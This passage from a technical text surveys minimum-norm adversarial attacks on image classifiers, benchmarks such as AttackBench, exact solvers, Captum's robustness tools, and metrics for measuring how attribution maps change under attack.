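$$\min_\delta \lVert \delta \rVert_2^2 + c \cdot \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} z_i(x+\delta) - z_t(x+\delta),\, 0\Big).$$

The penalty falls to zero once $t$ has the highest logit, leaving only the size of the change to minimize. The constant $c$ balances the two terms. In tests on MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with $c$ below 0.1. With $c$ above 1 it always succeeded, but made larger changes than necessary. C&W therefore runs a binary search for the smallest $c$ that works. In the original comparison of penalties, this search used 20 rounds of 10,000 gradient steps each.

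Szegedy and colleagues had also minimised a weighted sum, but with cross-entropy as the penalty. Carlini and Wagner tried seven penalties and found the best gave changes about a third as large as the worst. Cross-entropy did badly because its gradient averaged about $2^{-20}$ near the original image and $2^{-1}$ near the adversarial example, so a value of $c$ large enough to start the search is far too large by the end.

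C&W also ensures that the result is a valid image. It writes each pixel as $(\tanh(w)+1)/2$ and searches over $w$, so no pixel can leave the range from 0 to 1. A stored image allows only 256 levels per colour channel, and rounding to those levels can undo a very small change. The attack therefore rounds the result and, if the prediction reverts, adjusts single pixels until it flips again. In one extreme case on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel was enough to change the prediction.

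C&W is slow, and later methods get similar results much faster. One of them, Decoupling Direction and Norm (DDN), comes within 5% of C&W's ℓ2 distance on MNIST after 100 iterations, compared with 54,007 for C&W, according to *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018). DDN runs a projected gradient attack whose budget changes at every step. The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) of Pintor and colleagues extends this idea to other norms:

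1. If the search has not yet found an adversarial example, estimate the remaining distance with the linear formula, as the margin divided by the appropriate norm of its gradient. Set the budget to the current size of the change plus this estimate.
2. If the current input is adversarial, save it if it is the closest so far, and shrink the budget by a small fraction.
3. If the current input is not adversarial but an earlier one was, enlarge the budget by a small fraction.
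4. Take a gradient step that lowers the margin, project the result back into the new budget and clip it to the valid range.
5. Repeat with smaller and smaller adjustments.

On the three-input model, the first estimate under ℓ∞ is already the exact answer, 0.057. On a deep network, the budget overshoots and undershoots, and the input moves back and forth across the boundary towards a nearby minimum. DDN uses cross-entropy and works only in ℓ2, because it rescales every change to fill the budget. FMN uses the margin, which saturates less, and also handles ℓ1, ℓ∞ and ℓ0 (the number of changed entries).

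### Different attacks can rank models differently

The size of an adversarial perturbation is only an upper bound on the smallest change that alters the prediction, so a weak minimum-norm attack overstates robustness, just as a weak PGD attack does.

Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, developed an attack that approaches the boundary from the other side. It starts from an image that the model already assigns to another class, moves towards the original until it reaches the boundary, and then follows the boundary to a closer point. They compared its median ℓ2 distance over 1,000 images with those of C&W and DDN, after tuning the settings of each attack:

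| Model | C&W | DDN | Brendel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network | 3.24 | 1.59 | 1.15 |
| MNIST network trained for provable robustness | 2.78 | 1.95 | 1.62 |
| Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Undefended ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.13 |

On the CIFAR-10 network, the attacks find almost the same distance. On the first MNIST network, the distance C&W finds is nearly three times the new attack's, although C&W did slightly better than DDN on MNIST in the tests that introduced DDN. C&W also makes this network look more robust in ℓ2 than the provably trained one, while the other two attacks make it look less robust. On ResNet-50, DDN does badly instead. As with AutoAttack, the remedy is to run several attacks, here keeping the smallest change found for each image.

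### Turning distances into a metric

A list of distances, one for each image, can give several metrics. Suppose attacks have found the exact ℓ∞ distances for two models on five images. A distance of 0 means that the model misclassifies the original image.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Distances | 0, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.10 | 0, 0.035, 0.035, 0.035, 0.035 |
| Robust accuracy at 8/255 (0.031) | 40% | 80% |
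| Robust accuracy at 0.04 | 40% | 0% |
| Median distance | 0.03 | 0.035 |
| Area under the accuracy curve, up to 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.028 |

The attack success rate at a budget, counted over all inputs, is one minus the robust accuracy, so it is 60% for model A at 8/255. The median is the budget at which half of the inputs have failed. Model B does better on both metrics, but model A would do better at a slightly larger budget of 0.04.

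Plotting robust accuracy against attack budget avoids having to choose a single budget. In *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, Bouniot, Audigier and Loesch (2021) recommend measuring the area under this curve and dividing it by the largest budget included. They argue that some defended models do better against small changes and others against large ones, and that testing at only one budget would miss this. If the curve continues until accuracy reaches zero, the undivided area equals the average distance, so for model A it is (0 + 0.02 + 0.03 + 0.05 + 0.10)/5 = 0.04.

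The area still depends on where the curve stops. With a limit of 0.035, model B would again score higher, 0.028 to 0.024. For CIFAR-10, Bouniot and colleagues consider limits of 16/255, beyond which they say a person begins to see the change, and 30/255, beyond which the class becomes hard to recognise. Publishing the whole curve lets readers apply their own limit.

### AttackBench

The same curves can compare attacks on one model. A better attack lowers accuracy at smaller budgets, leaving less area under the curve. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) used this comparison to rank 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks, drawn from six software libraries and the inventors' own code. It tested the implementations on five CIFAR-10 models and a selection of them on four ImageNet models.

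Earlier comparisons often gave some attacks more computation than others. AttackBench allows each attack a total of 2,000 forward and backward passes through the model per image. It keeps the closest adversarial example each attack finds, whereas many implementations return only the last one. Attacks such as PGD work within a fixed perturbation budget, so AttackBench searches for the smallest budget at which they succeed.

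The benchmark then combines all the attacks into an empirical best attack, which takes the smallest distance that any of them found for each image. An attack's optimality score on one model is

$$\frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A^*} ,$$

where $\rho$ is the clean accuracy, $\varepsilon_0$ is the budget at which the combined attack brings accuracy to zero, and $A$ and $A^*$ are the areas under the curves of the tested attack and the combined attack, up to $\varepsilon_0$. The score is 1 if the attack always matches the best distance and 0 if it never succeeds within $\varepsilon_0$.

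Suppose the distances for model A come from the combined attack, and a second attack finds 0, 0.03, 0.03, 0.06 and 0.12. With $\varepsilon_0$ = 0.10, the last value counts as 0.10 because the attack fails within the range. The second attack's area is then 0.044, compared with 0.04 for the combined attack. Clean accuracy is 80%, so the second attack's score is (0.08 − 0.044)/(0.08 − 0.04), or 90%.

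Averaged over the five CIFAR-10 models, some of the scores were:

| Attack | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, targeted | 97.6% | 92.2% |
| Auto-PGD | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| DDN | – | 92.9% |
| FMN | – | 90.8% |
| FGSM (for ℓ2, a single gradient step) | 62.9% | 37.9% |
| DeepFool, Foolbox version | 46.8% | 40.6% |
| Brendel and colleagues' attack, Foolbox version | 32.0% | 30.9% |

Auto-PGD, a fixed-budget attack, is among the best at finding small changes when it is run with a search over budgets. FGSM, run with the same search, follows only a single direction for each image, and it found no adversarial example at any budget for 2.4% of the images. Most of the top attacks set the length of a step independently of the size of the gradient and shorten their steps as they go.

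The low score for Brendel and colleagues' attack seems to contradict their own results. The ℓ∞ version in the table found adversarial examples for only 42.9% of the images. Cinà and colleagues used default settings, and they report that the original code crashes if any starting image is not misclassified. The attack may still be strong with good starting points and careful tuning, but users don't get these by default.

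Other differences come from the code. One library's Auto-PGD made five random starts by default instead of one and ran out of passes before reaching small budgets. Its ℓ1 score on CIFAR-10 was about 26%, compared with 90.9% for the original. On ImageNet under ℓ∞, a version with the DLR loss scored 97%, while the original, with cross-entropy, scored 39.1%. Readers therefore can't judge how strong a paper's attack was from the name "Auto-PGD" alone.

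No attack in the benchmark scored 100%, which supports combining several attacks. The scores are relative to the smallest distance that any tested attack found, so the ranking can't show whether all of them missed a closer adversarial example.

### How far attacks overshoot

Exact solvers can find the true minimum, but only for small networks. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used the solver Reluplex, which represents a ReLU network as linear equations and ReLU constraints. Given a distance, Reluplex either proves that no adversarial example exists within it or returns one. The researchers started from C&W's result and used binary search to find the minimum to within 0.001.

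Their network had about 20,000 weights and classified MNIST digits with 97% accuracy. They attacked 10 images towards each of the nine wrong classes, on both this network and an adversarially trained copy. Some of the 90 runs in each setting timed out. In ℓ∞, 38 runs finished on the ordinary network and 81 on the adversarially trained one, and the changes C&W found were on average within 11.6% of the exact minimum on both. In ℓ1, they were within 6.3% on the adversarially trained network, but only six runs finished on the ordinary one, too few to support a conclusion.

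Some of C&W's errors were much larger than average. In many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than C&W's result, and for one image of a 9 the gap ranged from 21% to 47% depending on the target class. In the worst cases, the gradient at the original image pointed away from the nearest adversarial example and led the search to a poorer minimum. Starting with a small step in the right direction fixed this, but random steps made little difference, so random restarts can't be relied on to correct a bad minimum.

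The finished runs may also be the easier ones, because C&W's average ℓ∞ distance on the ordinary network was 0.042 for the 38 runs that finished and 0.063 for all 90.

Exact minima can also test a defence without relying on any attack. Among the 35 ℓ∞ runs that finished on both networks, adversarial training raised the average minimum from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. Because the minima are exact, this gain on those images holds against any future attack.

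Marro and Lombardi repeated the comparison on a much larger scale, with 2,241 MNIST images, 2,269 CIFAR-10 images and nine small networks for each dataset. They compared the smallest change found by six attacks and random noise with the exact ℓ∞ minimum. It exceeded the minimum by 4.1% on average on MNIST and by 2.2% on CIFAR-10. For 98.4% of the CIFAR-10 images, the error was smaller than one pixel level, 1/255. A straight line fitted to the attack distances explained over 99% of the variation in the true ones, so a researcher could correct for most of the error.

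These figures leave out the 12% of MNIST cases and 16% of CIFAR-10 cases in which the solver did not prove its answer optimal. The networks had at most about 80,000 parameters, and those with ordinary training classified only 48 to 56% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The experiment took about 45,000 processor-core hours. On small networks, the smallest change found by a pool of good attacks is probably close to the true minimum, but nobody can check this directly on the large networks that most explanation studies use.

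Determining whether any adversarial example exists within a fixed budget is easier than finding the closest one. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) determines this for all but 0.31% of the test images on a CIFAR-10 network with more than 100,000 units. In its tests, PGD missed some adversarial examples within the budget.

### Captum's tools on CIFAR-10

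Captum, an open-source library from Facebook for explaining PyTorch models, includes the FGSM and PGD attacks and two tools for measuring robustness. AttackComparator runs a model on the original inputs and on any set of altered versions, and reports a metric for each. If an alteration is random, the tool can repeat it and record the mean, highest and lowest result for each image. MinParamPerturbation raises one setting of an attack, such as its strength, until the prediction is wrong.

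Captum's tutorial applies both to a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10. On 505 test images, AttackComparator gave these accuracies:

| Change to the image | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.2% |
| Gaussian blur, kernel size 3 | 52.1% |
| Random rotation of up to 30°, average of 100 | 48.6% |
| Random rotation, worst of 100 | 7.5% |
| Random rotation, best of 100 | 87.5% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.15 | 3.0% |

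In the "worst of 100" row, an image counts as correct only if the model is right on all 100 rotated copies. A typical rotation lowers accuracy by less than 9 points, but for most images that the model gets right, at least one rotation causes an error. FGSM had only one attempt per image, so how it ranks against rotation depends on how many attempts each attack gets. Adding more rotations to the 100 could lower the worst-case accuracy but not raise it.

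The value of ε is also easy to misread because the tutorial rescales pixels from [0, 1] to [−1, 1] before they enter the network, and FGSM acts on the rescaled values. Rescaling doubles every difference, so ε = 0.15 is 0.075 on the original scale, or about 19/255. This is more than twice the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255, which would be about 0.063 on the tutorial's scale. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) adjusts ε for the normalisation, so the change stays the same on the original pixel scale.

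The tutorial's PGD example has a related flaw. The code doesn't rescale the image from the 0 to 1 range to the network's −1 to 1 range before the attack, so the network receives a pale, low-contrast version of the picture. The attack does produce its target class, "ship", but it starts from a different input than the FGSM example does.

### Searching for the smallest setting

The tutorial uses MinParamPerturbation to find the smallest blur that changes the model's prediction for one photograph of a truck. It tries kernel sizes of 1, 3, 5 and so on, which are the widths in pixels of the window the blur averages over. At 7, the prediction changes from "truck" to "car". The blur's strength is also random, so the tool tries each size up to five times and stops at the first wrong prediction. Another run could return a different size, and more attempts per size would tend to lower the result.

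A kernel size of 7, an FGSM budget of 0.15 and a rotation of 20° measure different things, so they can't be compared directly, and a smaller number doesn't mean a smaller change. To compare such results, a researcher has to measure the difference between the original and altered images using the same norm and pixel scale. Even then, the norm may not match what a person sees, because a slight rotation can change many pixel values a great deal and still look harmless.

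MinParamPerturbation can use linear search, which tries every value in order, or binary search, which tries the middle of the range, discards half of it and repeats. Binary search is faster, but it assumes that once a change is large enough to cause an error, every larger change causes one too. Suppose a model is wrong at kernel sizes 7 and 9, right from 11 to 19 and wrong again from 21. With a range of 1 to 31, Captum's binary search tries 15 first, finds the prediction correct and discards everything below it. It ends at 21 and never tests 7.

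The tutorial's results suggest the assumption is unsafe. The model classifies 57.2% of the original images correctly, but for 87.5% of the images it classifies at least one rotated copy correctly. So further changes to an image can restore the right answer. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also noticed that FGSM could fail on some images even with a very large ε. Linear search is safer, although it can still miss an error that occurs only between two of the values it tries.

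Another problem is that running the search on whole batches would make the model look far more fragile than it is. Captum's *Robustness* documentation recommends one image at a time, because with a batch the default search finds the smallest value that fools the model on at least one image. In the Captum source code, the default check requires every prediction in the batch to be correct, so the search can stop at its first value if the model already misclassifies one of the original images. With an accuracy of 57.2%, a random batch of five has only about a 6% chance of containing no misclassified image.

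### Removing pixels in order of attribution

The tutorial also uses MinParamPerturbation with an attribution map. It divides the 32-by-32-pixel truck image into 64 blocks of 4 by 4 pixels. Feature ablation replaces one block at a time and uses the resulting drop in the "truck" logit as that block's attribution score. The search then blacks out pixels, starting with those that have the highest scores, until the prediction changes. The minimum it finds is 304 of the 1,024 pixels, which changes the prediction to "frog". The removed areas include the front of the truck and parts of the background.

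The true count is slightly higher because the code also removes the block at the threshold. Unless two blocks have the same score, a setting of 304 blacks out 320 pixels, or 20 of the 64 blocks. Feature ablation also replaces blocks with a different colour than the removal step does. It sets the rescaled values to zero, which is mid-grey, while the removal step sets the original values to zero, which is black. The test therefore measures the effect of black blocks using scores based on grey ones.

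The figure of 304 pixels is the minimum for one fixed order, so a smaller set might also change the prediction. Feature ablation scores each block on its own, so it can miss two blocks that matter only in combination. An attack that aims to change as few pixels as possible can recompute its scores as it goes. The Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack, which *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* describes, uses gradients to find the most influential pixels, changes them, then computes a new map and repeats.

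Removing pixels in order of attribution tests whether the map identifies the pixels the prediction depends on. If it does, changing the prediction should take fewer removals than in a random order. The tutorial doesn't make this comparison, so its result means little. If blacking out 20 random blocks also changed the prediction from truck to frog, the map would be no better than random selection.

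The removal test can't show whether a map is stable, because it uses only one map, computed on the original image. A map that identified the important blocks might still change completely after a tiny change to the image. A map that highlighted the centre of every image would be perfectly stable under any attack, but it wouldn't show how the model reached a particular prediction. To test stability on the truck, a researcher would make a small change to the image with an attack such as FGSM, compute the 64 block scores again and measure how much they had changed.

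## How is a change in an explanation measured?

An explanation distance measures how much two attribution maps differ as a single number. Some distances compare the scores, some compare only their order, and others compare only the locations of the highest scores, so the same two maps can be close by one distance and far apart by another. The result also depends on which class the maps explain, how the researcher scales them, and which images the researcher includes.

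### Distances between two maps

Let $a$ be the map before the attack and $b$ the map after it, each with $d$ scores. The ℓ1 distance between them is $\sum_i |a_i - b_i|$. The mean squared error, $\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (a_i - b_i)^2$, gives more weight to a few large differences. Both depend on scale, so doubling every score in both maps doubles the ℓ1 distance and quadruples the mean squared error. *eXIAA* (2025), a paper on attacks against explanations of ImageNet classifiers, therefore divides the ℓ1 distance by the sum of the absolute scores in the original map and reports a percentage. Cosine similarity, $a^\top b / (\lVert a \rVert_2 \lVert b \rVert_2)$, does not depend on scale because it compares only the directions of the two maps.

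None of these formulas uses the positions of the pixels, so the result is the same whether a bright spot moves by one pixel or to the far side of the image.

Rank correlations compare only the order of the scores. Spearman's coefficient is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. Kendall's is the number of feature pairs that keep their order minus the number that swap, divided by the number of pairs. Both coefficients are 1 for the same order, about 0 for unrelated maps and −1 for a reversed order. Because the size of the scores doesn't count, a map with nearly all its weight on one pixel can match a map that is almost flat. Rank correlations also give every feature equal weight. Most pixels in an image may have scores near zero, and tiny changes among them can lower the correlation even if the important pixels keep their scores.

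Top-k overlap compares the $k$ highest-scoring features before and after an attack. If $S$ is the set before the attack and $T$ the set after it, the overlap is $|S \cap T|/k$. A variant called intersection over union (IoU), or Jaccard overlap, divides by $|S \cup T|$ instead of $k$. When half of the top features coincide, the overlap is 0.5 but the IoU is 0.33. Neither measure depends on the order of features within the top $k$ or on the features outside it.

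The structural similarity index (SSIM) comes from research on image quality. *Same Predictions, Different Reasons* (2026), which compares a network's explanations before and after quantization, a form of compression, gives it as

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + C_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + C_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+C_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+C_2)} ,$$

where $\mu$ is a mean, $\sigma^2$ a variance, $\sigma_{ab}$ the covariance, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Researchers often compute it in small windows and average the results, which makes it sensitive to local patterns. But a window that is blank in both maps scores 1, so two sparse maps can have a high SSIM although their few bright spots are in different places.

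Maps can be compared indirectly by scoring how well each one matches an object mask, which marks where the object is. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021) uses the IoU between the pixels with positive attribution and a box around the object. *SAM* (2020) treats localisation as a reasonable stand-in for correctness on ImageNet, where most photographs centre on one object. Localisation is a poor measure of change, however, because a map covering the left half of a dog can get the same score as one covering the right half. A map may also correctly move off the object if the model itself has begun to rely on the background.

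Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, computed three of these measures on the same maps, before and after changes such as rotation, noise and JPEG compression. On ImageNet the averages included:

| Method | SSIM | Spearman, rescaled | Top-100 IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 0.885 | 0.966 | 0.314 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.706 | 0.603 | 0.060 |
| LIME | 0.342 | 0.582 | 0.072 |

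Integrated Gradients is twice as stable as LIME by SSIM but slightly less stable by IoU. In the middle column, the benchmark rescales Spearman's coefficient from the range −1 to 1 to the range 0 to 1, so unrelated maps would score 0.5, and the 0.603 for Integrated Gradients corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.21. GradCAM leads partly because its maps are coarse. On a convolutional network, it enlarges a 7 by 7 grid of values to the size of the image, which smooths away small changes.

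### The linear model before and after its attack

The three-input model with weights (0.5, −1, 2) shows how much depends on the explanation method. FGSM with a budget of 0.1 moves the input from (0.4, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.3, 0.3, 0) and the score from 0.2 to −0.15, so the prediction flips. The gradient is (0.5, −1, 2) at both points. Gradient times input changes from (0.2, −0.2, 0.2) to (0.15, −0.3, 0). With both maps explaining the positive class, the measures give:

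| Measure | Gradient | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 distance | 0 | 0.35 |
| Mean squared error | 0 | 0.0175 |
| ℓ1 distance as a share of the original map | 0% | 58% |
| Cosine similarity | 1 | 0.77 |
| Spearman correlation | 1 | 0.87 |
| Kendall correlation | 1 | 0.67 |
| Top-2 overlap | 1 | 1 |
| SSIM, one window, maps rescaled to 0–1 | 1 | 0.92 |

The attack leaves the gradient map unchanged, so no distance can detect it from that map. Gradient times input is complete on this model, so the sum of its entries must fall by 0.35, the same amount as the model's score. The ℓ1 distance is also 0.35 because every entry moved in the same direction. If some had risen and others fallen, the distance would have been larger than the change in the score.

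The table ranks features by their signed scores. For gradient times input, the first and third features are tied before the attack, so only two of the three pairs keep an order and Kendall's coefficient is 2/3. Ranking by absolute value would make the rank correlations meaningless, because all three absolute scores are 0.2 before the attack and so have no order. A paper therefore has to state whether it ranks signed or absolute scores, as part of defining its measure.

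### Maps that move by a few pixels

If a line of high scores one pixel wide moves one pixel to the side, top-k overlap can drop from 1 to 0, although a person would see the same map. Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, object that this makes explanations look more fragile than they are. Their alternative, called LENS, counts a top pixel as matched if it lies near a top pixel of the other map:

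$$\frac{|N_w(S) \cap T|}{k} ,$$

where $N_w(S)$ contains every pixel in a square window of width $2w+1$ around each pixel in $S$. For one attacked photograph of a flower, with $k$ = 1000, the plain overlap between two Integrated Gradients maps was 0.14. Allowing a shift of up to two pixels raised it to 0.40 or 0.62, depending on which map had the windows. When they also forced the selected pixels to be spread out, the overlap reached 0.95.

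The objection is sound, but the new scores are hard to interpret without a chance level, because a larger window can only raise the score. On MNIST with $k$ = 100, allowing a shift of one pixel raised the overlap from about 40% to over 90%. That shift gives each top pixel a window of nine positions, so 100 pixels can cover up to 900 positions, and an MNIST image has only 784. The top pixels cluster, so they cover fewer than that, but some of the increase probably comes from the window size alone. Running the same measure on two unrelated maps would show how much.

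Kamath and colleagues also ran a survey in which 70% of the answers agreed with LENS and 30% with top-k overlap, but the counting favoured LENS. An answer counted for LENS if the participant found the two maps the same, found them different but both relevant to the image, or preferred the map from the altered image. Only a preference for the original map counted for top-k overlap.

Shifting the image causes a similar problem. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar move some images 20 pixels sideways and compare the maps pixel by pixel, so a map that correctly followed the object would score badly. This may partly explain their finding that rotations and shifts disturb explanations more than noise does. The comparison would be fairer if they first moved the shifted image's map back.

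### Measures that search a neighbourhood

A distance compares two maps, but says nothing about other small changes to the same input. Several stability metrics search for the worst case around an input or average over its neighbours. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed the local Lipschitz estimate, the largest change in the explanation per unit of change in the input:

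$$\hat{L}(x) = \max_{\lVert x' - x \rVert \le r} \frac{\lVert E(x) - E(x') \rVert_2}{\lVert x - x' \rVert_2} .$$

$E(x)$ is the attribution map at $x$, and $r$ is the radius of the neighbourhood. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola treated the explanation method as a black box and searched with Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to choose the next point to try. They allowed 200 evaluations for most methods and 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slow. A shorter search is more likely to miss the worst case, so this would tend to make those two methods look more robust. No value of the estimate is ideal in itself, and they use it only to compare methods.

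On the linear model, the estimate is 0 for the gradient and 2 for gradient times input. The search reaches 2 by changing only the third input, which has the largest weight. The FGSM step changes the prediction most, but its ratio is only 1.32, so it does not change the explanation most per unit of distance.

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, drop the denominator. Their max-sensitivity is

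$$\max_{\lVert x' - x \rVert \le r} \lVert E(x') - E(x) \rVert .$$

Max-sensitivity stays finite for ReLU networks, while a Lipschitz estimate can be unbounded. The gradient of a ReLU network can jump from one linear piece to the next, and the Lipschitz estimate divides that jump by a distance that can be arbitrarily small. Researchers estimate max-sensitivity by random sampling, often with 50 samples, which can miss the worst case just as a weak attack can.

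Max-sensitivity also doesn't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. With an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 and ℓ1 distance between maps, gradient times input on the linear model has a max-sensitivity of 0.35. The FGSM step changes the map by this amount, but so does the opposite step, to (0.5, 0.1, 0.2), which raises the score to 0.55 and makes the prediction more secure.

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, argue that an explanation should vary where the model's behaviour does. They divide the relative change in the explanation by a change in the input or in the model:

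$$\max_{x'} \frac{\left\lVert \dfrac{E(x) - E(x')}{E(x)} \right\rVert_p}{\max\big(D(x, x'),\, \epsilon_{\min}\big)} .$$

The division by $E(x)$ is entry by entry, and the maximum is taken only over nearby inputs with the same predicted class. $D$ is the norm of the relative change in the input for relative input stability, the norm of the relative change in a hidden layer's activations for relative representation stability, and the norm of the change in the logits for relative output stability. The constant $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero. All three metrics, despite their names, are higher when the explanation is less stable.

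Relative change exaggerates small differences when the original score is close to zero. A background pixel whose attribution rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 changes by 9,900% and can dominate the result.

Another weakness of relative output stability is that it can indicate extreme instability even when both maps are exact accounts of how the inputs add up to the score. On the linear model, for example, the input (0.3, 0.3, 0.175) is within 0.1 of the original and has the same score, 0.2. Gradient times input gives (0.15, −0.3, 0.35) there, an ℓ1 distance of 0.30 from the original map. Because the output has not changed, the denominator is $\epsilon_{\min}$. If that is 0.001, the ratio is about 935 in ℓ2.

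### Can a metric separate the model from the explainer?

In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue that the older metrics confuse weaknesses in the model with weaknesses in the explanation method. These metrics treat inputs as similar if they are numerically close, but a model that is not robust may behave very differently on close inputs. Its explanations should then differ too, but the metrics wrongly count the change as a fault in the explanation method. In one of their tests, the model misclassified about half of the noisy copies when the uniform noise was up to 0.05 per pixel, and 85% when it was up to 0.06.

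Their alternative, output similarity-based robustness (OSR), averages the explanation distance over inputs that the model itself treats as similar:

$$\mathrm{OSR}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}} \lVert E(x) - E(\tilde{x}) \rVert_2, \quad |z_y(x) - z_y(\tilde{x})| \le \delta, \quad \lVert x - \tilde{x} \rVert_2 \le \rho ,$$

where $z_y$ is the logit of the predicted class. A lower value means a more stable explanation. To produce the similar inputs, they train a separate generative adversarial network for each image.

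Kiourti and colleagues tested OSR on two models for each of three datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays). One model was well trained, and the other had seen the training data only once or twice. An older sensitivity metric ranked Integrated Gradients last on the well-trained CIFAR-10 model but fourth on the poorly trained one. OSR ranked the explanation methods in the same order on both models for every dataset. They conclude that OSR measures the explanation method independently of the model.

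The diagnosis is right, but the experiment does not establish that OSR solves the problem. A model can produce the same logit for different reasons. In the linear model, the logit is unchanged at (0.3, 0.3, 0.175), but an exact explanation still changes by 0.30. In a deep network, the gradient can also differ between two inputs with the same logit, and a gradient map that shows this difference accurately describes the model.

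The logit condition was also loose in practice. Kiourti and colleagues set $\delta$ to 5, a high value chosen so that the main limit would be the requirement to keep the same prediction. Researchers can impose that requirement more simply by discarding neighbours whose prediction changed, and the sensitivity metric in the comparison already includes it. The generator's loss, as printed, also conflicts with the definition. It is zero once the logit has fallen by $\delta$ or more and positive when it has fallen by less, so it pushes the logit away from its original value. The paper reports that the generated images still stayed within $\delta$.

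A constant ranking could also have other causes. OSR uses raw ℓ2 distances, so a method with larger scores tends to look less stable on any model. The older metric also uses raw distances, but its ranking changed, so scale can't fully explain the constant ranking. However, the older metric takes its neighbours from the training set, while OSR generates them, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the logit condition. A fairer test would normalise the maps and use the same neighbours for both metrics, with and without the condition.

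### Which class to explain

After an attack changes the model's prediction, the researcher can explain either the original class or the new one. If the model now classifies a photograph of a dog as a cat, the map can show which parts of the image count towards "dog" or which count towards "cat". Explaining "dog" both before and after the attack keeps the class fixed, so any difference between the two maps comes from the change to the input. Explaining "cat" after the attack produces the map that a user would see.

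The choice of which class to explain can triple the measured change. In the linear model, the score for the negative class is minus the score for the positive class. If the second map explains the predicted class, gradient times input goes from (0.2, −0.2, 0.2) to (−0.15, 0.3, 0), and the ℓ1 distance is 1.05 instead of 0.35. The signed gradient map, which did not change when the class was fixed, reverses sign, but taking absolute values hides the reversal.

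Changing the class being explained changes the map even without an attack. On the original input, the maps for the two classes are (0.2, −0.2, 0.2) and (−0.2, 0.2, −0.2), a distance of 1.2. A study that explains the new class after an attack should therefore also explain that class on the original image, to separate the effect of the attack from the effect of changing the class. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) keeps the class fixed when it computes max-sensitivity.

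### How to scale the maps

Attribution methods produce scores of very different sizes, so researchers often normalise the maps before comparing them. This can change which method ranks as more stable. Suppose an attack changes one method's map from (4, 2) to (2, 1) and another's from (0.4, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.4). The raw ℓ1 distances are 3 and 0.4, so the second method looks more stable. Dividing each map by the sum of its absolute scores gives distances of 0 and 0.67, which makes the first look more stable.

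Both answers are valid. The first method's scores halved but kept their proportions, while the second method's two features swapped places. A user who sees only a heat map, with colours scaled to the highest score, would notice only the second change. For a complete method, though, the halving may correctly reflect a fall in the class score, and normalisation removes that information. In the linear model, the first input's contribution falls from 0.2 to 0.15, but its share of the absolute total stays at one third.

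*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* scales each map to unit norm, and Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar rescale each map to the range from 0 to 1 before computing SSIM. Rescaling to that range can let a single extreme pixel compress all the other scores into a narrow part of it. Reporting one raw and one normalised distance would show whether a result depends on the scaling.

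### Which attacks to count

Suppose that, for each of two models, the average explanation distance is 0.5 on images whose prediction flips and 0.1 on the others. If an attack flips 60% of the first model's predictions and 20% of the second's, the overall averages are 0.34 and 0.18. The second model's explanations appear much more stable, but the two models have the same averages within each group, so the difference comes entirely from how often their predictions flip.

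Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar deal with this by keeping only pairs with the same predicted class, and they report the share of images they kept. They found that without this filter, up to 99% of the pairs in some conditions would have compared explanations of different predictions. The exact shares may be unreliable because their tables conflict. The highest rates listed for the five types of change average 41%, but the average given for ImageNet is 63%.

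Filtering out images whose predictions change under attack lets a researcher measure how explanations change when the prediction stays the same. Measuring the effect of an ordinary attack on explanations requires the removed images too. Reporting the two groups separately is more informative than reporting only the filtered result or the overall average. The groups may still contain different kinds of images, since predictions with small margins flip more easily, so a comparison of two models should use images that fall in the same group for both.

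Papers can count different images toward an "attack success rate". In *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (2026), one experiment uses attacks meant to change the explanation but keep the label. Its success rate is the share of inputs whose label stays the same, so a rate of 100% would mean that no prediction flipped. The paper reports the change in the explanation separately, as a cosine similarity.

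### Random noise as a control

An attack may change an explanation just because it changes the pixels. To check this, a researcher can add random noise of the same size and measure the explanation distance again. The fairest noise to compare with FGSM moves every pixel by exactly ε, up or down at random. It matches the attack in all three norms, except where clipping reduces the change to a pixel. Uniform noise between −ε and ε has the same maximum but only about 58% of the ℓ2 size.

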